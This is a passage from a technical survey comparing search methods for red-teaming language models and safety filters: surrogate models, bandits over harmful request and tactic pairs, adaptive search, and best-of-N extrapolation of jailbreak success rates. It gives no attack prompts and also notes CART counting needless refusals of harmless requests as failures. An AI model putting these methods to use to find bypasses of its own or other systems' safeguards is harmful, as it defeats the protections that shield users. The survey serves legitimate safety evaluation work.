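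Most of the transformations rarely succeeded when used alone. Their average success rate was 14.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 11.9% on DeepSeek's model and 7.0% on GPT-4 Turbo, and one transformation produced roughly half of these successes.

Bugnot and colleagues count a pair as successful if both transformations remain recognisable in the final prompt and the pair has a higher success rate than either one alone. Depending on the target, 5% to 14% of the 132 pairs (about 7 to 18) met this standard. No pair outperformed both its parts on all three targets.

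Some of the other pairs failed because one rewrite erased the other, leaving only a single transformation in the final prompt. In others, both changes survived but interfered with each other or made no difference. The paper doesn't count each kind of failure separately, so it doesn't show how often two changes actively cancel each other.

Erasure can't be the whole explanation, however. The team excluded about half of the pairs because too few prompts kept both changes, but only about 10% to 25% of the remaining pairs succeeded. In one group of pairs, both changes survived in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, yet fewer than 1% of those prompts succeeded.

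The count of successful pairs is uncertain. Bugnot and colleagues calculate a pair's success rate only from the prompts that kept both changes, but the single rates from all 520. If the surviving prompts contain easier requests, the pair looks better than it is. Any positive difference also counts as a success, however small. On DeepSeek's model, a pair needed only slightly more than 134 surviving prompts to stay in the analysis, and with 134 prompts, a 10% success rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

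#### What this means for an additive surrogate

The simplest surrogate gives each slot value its own effect and adds these effects. Suppose a plain request succeeds 1% of the time, one change raises this to 10%, and another raises it to 15%. Adding the gains in percentage points predicts 24% for the two changes together. Logistic regression without interaction terms adds effects on the log-odds scale instead, and predicts 66%. In the grid that Bugnot and colleagues tested, combining changes usually worked no better than the stronger change alone, which in this example would mean a success rate of 15% or less.

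A search that relied on the additive prediction would use much of its budget testing combinations of values that work well separately, and it could miss values that work only in a particular combination. In the 36-configuration grid from Maple and colleagues, for example, the same one-step change in one setting on Llama-3.1-8B lowers the success rate from 6% to 5% at one value of a second setting but raises it from 1% to 17% at another, so no single effect for that step can fit both results.

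A surrogate can include a separate effect for every pair of values, but it then has many more parameters to estimate. For the template with five slots and ten values per slot, an additive model has 46 parameters, and the pairs add another 810. With only a handful of bypasses in the first batch, the team can't estimate most of them without strong assumptions. A Gaussian process can represent combinations without listing them, provided that its covariance isn't additive, but it still needs results from prompts similar to the ones it predicts.

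Templates should be somewhat easier than chains of rewrites, because filling one slot doesn't erase another. But the filter or model can still respond to a combination of values in a way that can't be predicted from each value separately.

### A complete library in visual question answering

Wan and Wang (2026) ran a much larger complete test in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. In *M3-Test*, they combined five kinds of image change, such as blur, with five kinds of text change, such as typing errors. Each kind had four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. They tested four open models on 1,500 questions, using every combination, the 40 single changes and the unchanged question, and collected 2.6 million responses.

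A failure in this study is a wrong or badly formatted answer, so it provides no direct evidence about safety. But the team has the full set of results and can check what any shorter test would have missed.

Wan and Wang looked at the questions that a model answered correctly both without changes and under each of the 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL had 540 such questions. Only 0.5% of its answers to the 400 combinations were failures, but 29% of the questions had at least one failure. If failures at that rate were independent, 87% of the questions would have had at least one, so the failures are again concentrated in a subset of the questions.

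The team then used the stored results to simulate shorter tests. One obvious test covers the 25 combinations in which both changes are at full strength. Of the questions that passed all 25, 14% failed elsewhere in the library. Of those that passed all 100 combinations in which the two changes have equal strength, 8% failed elsewhere. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the figures were 11% and 7%.

#### Did the failures recur?

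Wan and Wang also reran every recorded failure of the two Qwen models and an equal number of matched combinations that had passed. About 90% of the failures recurred, and 97% and 95% of the affected questions, for the two models respectively, failed again under at least one combination. This is good evidence that the models' weaknesses on these questions are real, and it partly provides the control missing from the experiments on attack families.

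Among the combinations that had passed, 0.27% failed on the rerun for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.64% for Qwen3-VL. Wan and Wang take this as a sign that random variation is too small to matter. This seems premature, because passes outnumber failures by about 200 to one. If those rates held across the whole library, the number of new failures in a second full run would be about half the first run's total for Qwen2.5-VL and one and a half times that total for Qwen3-VL. However, the rates are based on only three and seven failures, and the matched combinations may be more fragile than average. A second run of the complete library would show whether the variation matters.

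#### Replaying different search orders

Once the results are stored, researchers can compare search methods without calling the model again. Wan and Wang let each method try 25 distinct combinations per question and measured the share of affected questions it found.

| Order of testing | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Covering arrays | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest changes first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
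| Learned from three other models | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Learned from the same model | 81.3% | 80.8% |

The learned orders rank combinations by how often they caused failures on other images. They are fixed in advance, so they don't adapt to new results as a surrogate would, but they nearly double the share that random testing finds. Orders learned from other models work almost as well as those learned from the model under test. After 10 queries, the order learned from other models finds about 70%, compared with about 30% for strongest-first. By 200 queries, all the methods find nearly the same share.

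This looks more promising for reusing old results than the transformation pairs did, but the two studies tested different things. Bugnot and colleagues looked for pairs that beat both of their parts on every target. A ranking can carry over well even if no such pair exists, because it only has to put frequently failing combinations near the top.

The learned order also requires results from the other models. Collecting them from scratch would take between 327,000 and 420,000 calls, so the method makes most sense when earlier evaluations already exist.

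Strongest-first has no clear equivalent in a red-teaming template, since a genre or a tone has no strength. Developers also retrain filters in response to known attacks, so old results could go out of date faster than those for blurred photographs.

### The missing experiment on safety filters

A brief search of the preprint server arXiv found no study that tests every prompt from a large template against a safety filter and then replays random and surrogate-guided search on the stored results. Two studies come fairly close. Lee and colleagues compare guided and random search on fixed lists of prompts, but under limits such as 5,000 or 20,000 queries rather than with results for every prompt. *CART* (2026) compares adaptive search with re-running fixed benchmark cases and usually finds a higher failure rate with adaptive search, but those cases are the search's starting points and don't cover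 everything it could reach.

The experiment would be feasible for the template of 100,000 prompts. A filter that computes a fixed score from the text needs to be run only once on each prompt. A full system whose responses vary randomly could be run five times on each, which would take 500,000 responses, about a fifth as many as Wan and Wang collected. The team would then know how many bypasses it had recorded and could replay each search from thousands of random starting batches, which is impractical on a live system. One possible reason for the gap is that the stored results would include a list of working bypasses, which a team could not responsibly publish.

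### Does a longer list cover more kinds of harm?

Testing all 100,000 prompts covers the whole list, but many of the prompts may ask for much the same thing. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to measure how varied prompts are by using the model's internal activations. They record these activations for 100 varied harmful prompts, then use principal component analysis to find the 64 main directions in which the activations differ.

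The measure counts the directions that at least one prompt in a new test set activates strongly, and the pairs of directions that occur together. It also groups the original prompts into clusters and counts how many of these clusters the new prompts reach. The final figure is the average percentage change in six such scores.

Neuron coverage, the older approach, tracks activity across all of a network's neurons, including those unrelated to safety. When Wei and colleagues added harmless prompts to a test set, the average of five neuron coverage measures rose by 22% on one benchmark and 43% on another, while RACC rose by 1% and 3%. A team that judged its test set by neuron coverage could therefore raise its score by adding harmless prompts.

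RACC also rises with the variety of harms. Across three models, sets of 100 prompts scored 21% higher when they came from five categories of harm instead of two, and 52% higher when they came from ten, while neuron coverage hardly changed. Rephrased copies of existing prompts raised RACC less than new harmful prompts did (2% against 6% on one benchmark, 7% against 11% on the other), which suggests that filling a template with near-synonyms would make the test longer without adding much variety.

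The measure distinguishes successful attacks from ordinary harmful prompts less well. On one benchmark, adding successful attacks raised RACC by 18% on average, compared with 11% for the same number of ordinary harmful prompts. On the other benchmark, the increases were closer, at 7.7% and 5.8%, and for one of the three models they were nearly equal. The experiments covered only open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

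RACC's measure of breadth also depends on the prompts that defined its directions. When the test prompts came from categories missing from that first set, the score was 25% lower than when the categories matched. Wei and colleagues present this as evidence that the measure tracks specific harms and not just unusual text, which seems right. But it also means that covering kinds of harm missing from the first set adds less to a test set's score. Because the calculation needs the model's internal activations, outside testers of a closed system could only run it on a stand-in model.

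## Controlled comparisons of surrogate-guided and random search

Researchers who lack a stored result for every prompt can still compare searches by giving each one the same target, judge and number of calls. In 2023, Lee and colleagues used this method to compare their Gaussian process surrogate with random draws from fixed pools of 63,000 to one million prompts. Some prompts came from collections of human dialogue, and language models wrote the rest.

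Most of the experiments used small chatbots from before ChatGPT, such as BlenderBot, and counted a reply as a failure if a classifier scored it as offensive. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The design is still useful because it separately tests several components that later studies combine.

### Picking from a fixed pool

The table shows the share of tests that BlenderBot failed when each search had 20,000 queries. The fixed ranking tests the prompts that an offensiveness classifier scores highest, and is not updated with the test results. In the last column, the search may also replace up to three words in a prompt before testing it.

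| Pool (number of prompts) | Random | Surrogate | Fixed ranking | Surrogate plus classifier score | Surrogate plus editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated questions (1,000,000) | 0.8% | 10.3% | 7.8% | 12.4% | 39.1% |
| Generated questions (500,000) | 4.2% | 11.4% | 41.5% | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 (116,000) | 1.1% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% | 41.3% |
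| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2% | 50.2% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 65.2% |

Surrogate-guided search beat random search on every pool, with lifts between 2 and about 13. The lift can be low even when the surrogate predicts well, because a pool may contain too few failures to fill the tests. In Empathetic Dialogues, 2.8% of the 63,000 prompts, or about 1,760, caused failures. BlenderBot always gave the same reply to the same prompt in this experiment, so even a perfect search could have found only those 1,760 failures, which is 8.8% of its 20,000 tests. The surrogate found about 1,400 of them, or four fifths.

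In the pool of one million, the same calculation gives about 8,000 failures, of which the surrogate found roughly a quarter. Its lift there was five times as high, but it missed far more failures. Lift therefore means little unless the report also gives the budget as a share of the pool.

### A ranking that learns nothing

The fixed ranking did surprisingly well. On the pool of 500,000, it found almost four times as many failures as the surrogate that lacked the classifier's score. With the score, the surrogate beat the fixed ranking by 11 percentage points on that pool and almost 5 on the largest, but by less than one point on the other three. On two of those three, the search was already close to finding everything. In tests of two chatbots built on GPT-3.5, with 5,000 queries each, the fixed ranking reached 85.4% and 40.8%, compared with 76.3% and 40.4% for the surrogate without the score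 and 35.5% and 10.7% for random drawing.

In Wan and Wang's replayed tests of image questions, a fixed order learned from old results found nearly twice as much as random testing. If a study compares only random sampling with a search that learns as it runs, it may credit the learning with gains that a simple fixed ranking would also have produced.

However, Lee and colleagues scored the chatbots with a classifier that read the prompt and the reply together, so an offensive prompt could raise the score of a mild reply. That would favour any search that looks for offensive prompts.

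Their experiment with GPT-3 avoids this problem because its judge scored only the text that the model added to each prompt. With 10,000 queries, the fixed ranking produced toxic text in 24.0% of tests, worse than random drawing at 34.1%, while the surrogate reached 50.6% without the prompt's score and 59.1% with it. The results for profanity follow the same pattern. A search that learns can adjust when a high prompt score predicts less success with this target, which a fixed ranking can't do. This is probably the study's best evidence that learning from results helps.

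The GPT-3 experiment also comes closer than the others to the replay experiment that nobody has run on safety filters. It used stored responses and scores for a published set of 100,000 prompts, so the searches needed no new calls to the model.

### What editing added

Lee and colleagues emphasise the version with editing, which found failures at a rate of 39.1% on the largest pool, more than three times the 12.0% of the best competing method. The competitors were language models that wrote new test prompts after seeing examples of failures. These models had an advantage in the comparison because they learned from the target's replies to the entire pool. The 20,000 queries exclude the million extra calls needed to get those replies.

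On this pool, the success rate was 38.3 percentage points higher than with random drawing. Picking better prompts contributed 9.5 points and editing them contributed 28.8. Picking had the larger relative effect, multiplying the success rate by about 13, while editing multiplied it by a further 3.8. On the pool of adversarial dialogue, picking accounted for 25 of the 40 points gained. On the remaining three pools, it accounted for only about a tenth of the gain.

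Editing also takes the search outside the original pool of prompts. On Empathetic Dialogues, the version with editing produced about 8,260 failures, but the pool contains only about 1,760, so most of these failures must be prompts that were never in the pool. A search that edits its prompts therefore no longer has a fixed list against which to measure its coverage.

The study did not test random edits. A second surrogate chose the edits, so the 28.8 points combine the benefits of having many more prompts available and of choosing well among them. Replacing words at random in the same selected prompts would separate the two effects.

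The advantage over the competing methods remained when people judged the replies. Lee and colleagues took 500 tests from each method on the ConvAI2 pool and asked three human raters to vote on each. A majority judged 186 exchanges offensive for the version with editing and 48 for each of two competitors. The raters did not judge a sample from the random search, so the study has no human check on the lifts in the table.

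When the target was GODEL, another small chatbot, and the pool was adversarial dialogue, a language model trained on earlier failures succeeded more often than the editing version (53.5% of tests compared with 51.5%). But the trained model's successful prompts shared much more of their wording with each other.

### Where a filter was involved

Lee and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a built-in safety filter for sexual content. With 5,000 queries and a pool of 79,000 prompts, random sampling succeeded in 5.5% of tests, surrogate-guided search in 27.6%, and surrogate-guided search with editing in 71.3%.

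A test counted as a success when the filter flagged the image, so every success is an image that the filter would have stopped, and these figures should not be read as bypass rates. The experiment shows that a guided search can find many more images that the filter recognises, but it does not show which images the filter misses or how many. A search with this reward would even tend to avoid bypasses, because an unsafe image that the filter fails to recognise earns a low score.

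One version of the BlenderBot experiment is a better guide because the team first removed every prompt that the offensiveness classifier flagged, leaving only prompts that a similar input filter would let through. On the largest pool, random drawing succeeded in 0.6% of tests, the fixed ranking in 3.1%, the surrogate with the classifier's score in 6.4%, and the version that also edited prompts in 15.6%. On ConvAI2 the figures were 0.8%, 3.4%, 3.4% and 21.2%. Guidance therefore still helped after an input check had removed the obvious cases, although a BlenderBot reply classified as offensive is a much lesser failure than harmful instructions from a current model.

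### Random combination against a bandit

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) report a more recent comparison on models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used a public collection of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics (ways of presenting a request). In each trial, a language model writes a prompt from one request and one tactic, the target answers, and a judge returns a yes or no.

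The random search picks pairs at random. The guided search uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options, receives the result only for the option it chose, and uses descriptions of the options to predict the results of the others. At each step it draws 500 random pairs, scores each by Thompson sampling, and tests the highest-scoring pair. Both arms use the same prompt-writing model, target, judge and number of trials, so the comparison isolates the rule for choosing pairs much better than most published comparisons do.

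Zymet and colleagues ran two versions of the bandit. One favours exploring pairs whose results it can't yet predict, and the other favours exploiting what has already worked. The last column of the table gives the average similarity between successful prompts, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

| Target | Search | Successes in 10,000 trials | Different requests among them | Similarity of successful prompts |
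|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Random | 2,521 | 2,408 | 0.271 |
| Mistral-7B | Exploring | 3,626 | 3,021 | 0.270 |
| Mistral-7B | Exploiting | 5,673 | 2,613 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | Random | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Llama-3-70B | Exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Random | 1,830 | 1,763 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exploring | 2,465 | 2,240 | 0.269 |
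| Llama-3.3-70B | Exploiting | 5,579 | 1,900 | 0.353 |

On Mistral-7B, the success rate rose from 25.2% with random search to 36.3% with the exploring version and 56.7% with the exploiting version. On Llama-3-70B, the most resistant target, it rose from 8.8% to 15.5% and 45.0%, so the exploiting version succeeded about five times as often as random search. These gaps are far too large to come from sampling error within a run. However, a search that learns can take quite different paths in different runs, and the published rates don't include the spread across repeated runs.

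#### How much of the space the bandit saw

The collection contains about 672 million pairs. Ten thousand trials test about 0.0015% of them, and the five million candidates that the bandit scored make up less than 1%. This is guided sampling, so a run with no successes would not have shown that the untested pairs were safe.

Successes are also common in this space. If 8.8% of random pairs succeed against Llama-3-70B, a batch of 500 candidates should contain about 44 successful ones. The exploiting bandit only had to rank one of those 44 first, and over the whole run it did so a little less than half the time. This is better than the 8.8% expected by chance, but the task is much easier than finding a rare bypass.

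At that rate, random search takes about 11 trials on average to find its first success, compared with 4,762 in the earlier example of 20 bypasses among 100,000 prompts, so the bandit had almost no cold start. Its lift of 5 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do against a filter that stops all but a few prompts in ten thousand.

### More successes or more weaknesses?

On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version had 5.1 times as many successes as random search but succeeded on only 1.2 times as many different requests. It succeeded about four times on each of those requests, whereas random search almost never succeeded on the same request twice. The exploring version had about a third as many successes as the exploiting version but succeeded on more requests, 1,321 compared with 1,052. On all three targets, the exploring version succeeded on the most requests.

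A team that wants prompts to help it repair a system would probably do better with the exploring version. Its successful prompts were about as varied as those from random search (0.265 against 0.262 on Llama-3-70B), while those from the exploiting version were more alike (0.352). Zymet and colleagues leave the choice to the user, since some teams want to quickly find the themes where a system is weakest. A high success rate helps with that, though 4,500 successes do not amount to 4,500 separate problems.

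Successes are much less concentrated in particular tactics than in particular requests. A random draw of 4,500 pairs would include about 4,300 different requests and 3,800 different tactics. The exploiting version's 4,500 successes on Llama-3-70B include 1,052 requests and 2,933 tactics. Zymet and colleagues infer that the targets guard against particular kinds of request more than against particular kinds of tactic. This seems a fair reading, but the pattern could have other causes. Some requests in the collection may be so mildly harmful that a target answers them however they are worded. Chouldechova and colleagues found several such prompts in a well-known benchmark. The judge may also flag certain subjects too often.

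With three tactics per prompt instead of one, the exploiting version had fewer successes on Llama-3.3-70B (3,711 instead of 5,579), but they covered more requests (2,725 instead of 1,900). Random search with three tactics had 1,771 successes on 1,709 requests. The additional tactics seem to have kept the search from concentrating on a small set of requests, but they also lowered the success rate.

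Counting different requests is still a rough way to count weaknesses, because two differently worded requests may exploit the same weakness and one request may exploit several. Zymet and colleagues grouped the exploring version's successful requests on Llama-3-70B into 14 clusters by meaning, including fraud, privacy violations and mental health. They clustered only the bandits' successes, so there is no comparable figure for random search, which might well have reached all 14 clusters with fewer examples of each.

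The studies also use different measures of variety, which aren't interchangeable. Lee and colleagues measure shared wording with a score called Self-BLEU, which counts how many words and pairs of words each successful prompt shares with the others. By this measure, their guided searches found slightly more varied prompts than random drawing did. But the team had set that as a target, and the search adjusted its penalty for repeated wording to reach it. The result shows that a search can raise its success rate without repeating its wording, but the failures may still have the same cause, because two prompts can share no words and exploit the same gap.

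A repair experiment would test this more directly. The team would train one copy of the target on the random search's successes and another on the same number of the bandit's, then test both copies on new prompts. If the bandit's successes are mostly repeats, the copy trained on them should improve less.

### Moving a learned search to another target

A search trained on one system might need fewer queries on the next. Zymet and colleagues trained each version of the bandit for 10,000 trials on one target and then ran it for 5,000 trials on another without further learning.

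| Trained on | Tested on | Random | Exploring, transferred | Exploiting, transferred | Exploiting, trained on the tested target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 18.4% | 25.4% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 31.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

All four transferred searches beat random combination. Zymet and colleagues note that the gain relative to random is larger on the harder target (2.9 times, against 2.2 on the easier one), and suggest practising on weak models to find flaws in strong ones. But compared with training directly on the target, transfer works better from the stronger model to the weaker one. The exploiting version trained on Llama-3-70B did almost as well on Mistral-7B as the one trained there, while the version trained on Mistral-7B reached only 56% of the directly trained rate on Llama-3-70B. This makes sense if most of what gets past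 the stronger model also gets past the weaker one, but not the reverse.

The exploring version succeeded more often on Llama-3-70B when it was transferred from Mistral-7B (18.4%) than when it was trained on Llama-3-70B itself (15.5%). This is probably because the 15.5% is an average over a whole training run, including the early trials before the bandit had learned anything, while the transferred version starts with what it learned on Mistral-7B.

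Transfer could help defenders get a search past the cold start by training on an older, weaker version of their own system. They would still need the 10,000 training trials, but the older system may be cheaper to run. They would also carry over the narrowness of the earlier search. The exploiting version transferred to Llama-3-70B found successes that were more similar to one another than those of any other search in the study, at 0.364.

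The experiment can't show whether the two targets have the same weaknesses, because the same judge scored both. Suppose the judge tends to flag harmless answers on one subject as harmful. A bandit would learn to favour that subject on the first target and would keep succeeding with it on the second, even if neither model had said anything harmful. Scoring the transferred search with a different judge would help rule this out.

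### One judge for training and scoring

The same concern applies to the main results. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged whether the bandit had succeeded after each trial, and its verdicts also determine the success rates in the table. Because the bandit receives the same reward for a mistaken success as for a real one, it can learn to favor trials that the judge gets wrong, while random search encounters these mistakes only at the rate they occur. Some of the gap between the two methods could therefore come from judging errors, but measuring how much would require human labels. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have made errors in both directions and recommend repeating the work with other judges.

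The team used a second judge when testing the trained bandit on HarmBench. For each of the 400 requests, the bandit chose tactics until HarmBench's classifier classified an attempt as successful or 150 attempts had failed. It succeeded on all requests with Mistral-7B and on 93.4% with Llama-3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best of six competing methods on Llama-3-70B. The team copied the competitors' figures from an earlier paper and did not rerun those methods.

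This second test has no random arm, and random choice might also have done very well with 150 attempts. A request that succeeds on only 2% of independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150. Judge errors also accumulate over attempts, as they do over a grid of configurations. If the judge independently mistook 1% of safe responses for successes, 150 attempts would produce at least one false success for 78% of the requests that the target had handled safely every time. The HarmBench result is compatible with a good search, but it is much weaker evidence for one than the 10,000-trial comparison.

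All three targets are open models from 2023 and 2024 with no separate safety filter, so the results are about refusals by models well behind current ones. A filter might be easier to learn because it always gives the same text the same score, or harder if so few prompts get past it that the search has nothing to learn from.

### Adaptive search against stored cases

*CART*, which Microsoft Research published in September 2026, tests newer targets, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compares an adaptive search with static replay, which sends stored benchmark cases to the target unchanged, and uses the same judge to score both. Every target had a higher failure rate under the adaptive search than under static replay on all three families of cases.

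The search divides tests among 12 categories of risk by counting the tests and failures in each and applying Thompson sampling to those counts. This rule is simpler than a Gaussian process or a bandit that uses descriptions of its options. A category with no failures in a single test has the same average draw (one third) as one with three failures in ten, so the search doesn't abandon a category after one clean result. Part of the schedule is set without this rule, so that the search covers every category at the start and regularly returns to stored cases.

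The two arms had unequal budgets. In the smallest family, there were 76 stored cases to replay, while the adaptive search ran for 1,000 rounds. Rates can be compared across unequal numbers, but the longer run gave the adaptive search far more time to concentrate on whatever worked.

The adaptive search differs from replay in several ways at once. It chooses the category, and it has a language model write a new prompt each time after seeing the earlier results. One experiment suggests that the writing matters most. The experiment tested Kimi K2.6 in 49 runs, pairing each of seven models as test writer with each of seven as judge. All the runs used the same rule for choosing categories, but their failure rates ranged from 8.1% to 77.0%. Averaged over judges, the rate was 12.7% with the weakest writer and 57.8% with the strongest. The choice of writer accounts for about 74% of the variation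 between runs and the choice of judge for about 6%.

Replaying the stored cases gave failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge, so even the worst adaptive run found failures at a higher rate. This comparison doesn't show how much the allocation rule contributed. Measuring that would require a run in which the same model writes the tests but the search picks categories at random.

The two arms also tested different things. *CART* counts invented facts and refusals of harmless requests as failures, along with harmful content. On the family of cases taken from harmful-request benchmarks, attempts to break down refusals had one of the lowest failure rates of any category. False claims and needless refusals had some of the highest, and the stored prompts rarely tested for them.

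The adaptive search's advantage over replay shrinks when the comparison stays within one kind of ability. Three abilities have results from both methods for all seven targets, giving 21 comparisons of average risk score. The adaptive search scored higher in 13 and replay in eight. Some of these averages may rest on few tests, so the exact split isn't very reliable. It still suggests that part of the adaptive search's overall lead came from testing areas that the stored cases don't cover. That helps a red team, but a broader set of stored cases might have provided some of the same benefit without any learning.

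The paper warns that its failure rates describe what the search found, not how often the systems fail in use. In the tests of tool-using agents, one type of attack used most of the budget and produced most of the failures, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on how long the search stayed with that attack type.

### When independent sampling wins

Feedback can also make a search worse. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that, with 120 attempts per request, independent sampling beat two searches that refine their prompts from feedback in all twelve set-ups. However, a method that learns during the test beat independent sampling by 72.4% to 55.9% on average.

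How they counted success probably explains some of this. A request counted as broken if any of its attempts worked, which favors searches that try many different things. A search that keeps refining earlier prompts may use most of its 120 attempts on variations of a few bad ideas. Neither of the two losing searches used a statistical surrogate, so the result doesn't directly contradict the gains Lee and colleagues or Zymet and colleagues report.

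The size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure. On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting bandit's share of successful tests was five times that of random search, but it broke only about a fifth more requests at least once. A search that focused slightly more narrowly could have broken fewer requests than random search.

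## Repeated-sampling studies and the failures they miss

If one successful attempt is enough to count a request as broken, more attempts mean more broken requests. How many more depends on p, the probability that a given prompt produces a failure on a single try. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A prompt with p = 1% has a 5% chance of showing a failure in five tries and a 78% chance in 150.

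The value of p depends on the whole set-up, including the model's settings and the judge. It can lie between 0 and 1 even at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5%.

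### Same average, different curves

A published success rate is usually an average of p over many prompts. The four invented sets of prompts in this table all fail on 10% of single tries, but their results differ greatly when a team repeats each prompt.

| How p varies between prompts | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p = 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99% |
| Half have p = 20%, half have p = 0 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
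| Most are near 0, a few are high | 10% | 34% | 57% |
| One in ten always fails, the rest never do | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average failure rate, the share of prompts that fail at least once is highest when all prompts have the same rate p. Any variation in p lowers that share, because some tries go to prompts that have already failed and others to prompts that rarely fail. Applying 1 − (1 − p)^N to the average rate therefore overestimates how many prompts fail.

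Curves with different spreads can also cross. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two published attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. By their fitted distributions, the first succeeds on about 27% of single tries and the second on about 15%. The second had overtaken the first by 15 tries, and at 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the first. A ranking of attacks or defences by single tries can therefore be wrong for an attacker who can keep trying. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that models can also change rank when prompts are repeated. It used prompts based on AIRBench, a benchmark built from risk categories in laws and company policies.

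### Extrapolating from a few tries

Sending every request 1,000 times takes a lot of queries, so Feng and colleagues try to predict the result from fewer. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its average is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests have p close to 0. (The third row of the table is a Beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 1.8.)

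The team sends each request n times and counts the successes. It then finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. Averaging (1 − p)^N over the fitted distribution gives, for large N,

share broken after N tries ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests still unbroken shrinks as a power of N, and α alone sets how fast.

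A second version of the formula, which was usually more accurate, starts from the share S that the first n tries actually broke:

share broken after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − S) × (n/N)^α.

If 100 tries broke 60% of requests and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or about 80%.

#### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench requests in 12 set-ups, which combined three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. In each set-up they made 10,000 tries per request to measure how the share of requests broken changes with the number of tries. They then used 100 of these tries, drawn at random, to predict the share broken after 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

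The obvious alternative, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true p, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its errors come mainly from requests that never succeeded in the first 100 tries, because it sets their p to zero. A request with p = 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing all 100 tries, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs. For three set-ups, it predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466, 382 and 197 tries, and the measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

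These predictions are good, but they extend the data at most tenfold. They were also too low in nine of the 12 set-ups. In the worst case, the predicted value was 82.5% and the measured value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency. It is a problem for safety assessments because low predictions make the system look safer than it is.

#### When the assumptions break

The Beta distribution passed the team's goodness-of-fit tests in nine of the 12 set-ups. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many requests had a success rate near 0 or 1.

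A bigger problem for safety filters is that a Beta distribution gives no request a p of exactly 0, so the formula predicts that every request breaks eventually. But a filter that computes a fixed score from the text will block the same prompt every time. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never break, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. However, a small number of tries can't distinguish p = 0 from a very small p, and the long-run prediction depends on that difference.

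The formula also assumes that tries are independent. The experiment ensured this by generating a new attack prompt and a new response each time, so the formula's accuracy there doesn't show how well it works when tries affect one another. Real attackers learn from their failures, which can raise the chance of success on later tries. Providers can suspend an account or update a filter after suspicious attempts, which lowers that chance. A thousand tries that reuse the same ten attack prompts are also much less useful than a thousand with fresh prompts, because repeating a prompt that the system reliably refuses doesn't help.

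### Counting only prompts that succeed every time

Monteuuis and colleagues instead count an attack prompt as successful only if all k evaluations are positive. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p^k. A prompt with p = 90% has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times out of ten, but a practically 100% chance of succeeding at least once. As k grows, the share of prompts counted as successful approaches the share with p above 0 under the "any success" rule, and the share with p = 1 under the "every time" rule.

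The first rule is needed to estimate what a persistent attacker can achieve. The second is more useful for repairs, because a reliable bypass makes it easy to check whether a fix worked. If a bypass works on only 10% of tries, the same check takes 29 tries without a successful bypass.

In eleven set-ups with open models, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the team set the judge's temperature to zero. The judge had been giving different verdicts on the same material, so the experiment measured the judge's consistency rather than how often the attack prompts worked.

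Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict inflates success rates and recommend requiring more than five. This seems too strict, because a judge that correctly flags a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. The rule would therefore remove real successes as well as false ones. A majority vote would reduce the noise without this problem.

The size of the drop is also uncertain because the paper gives the number of prompts as ten in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts and five runs of each, a measured rate of 80% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%.

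### Five tries against 150

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how many failures a short test misses. They sent all 5,694 AIRBench prompts to two small open models, five times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. A hidden failure is a prompt with no failures in the five-sample run and at least one in the 150-sample run.

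| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per response, 5 tries | 7.50% | 0.63% |
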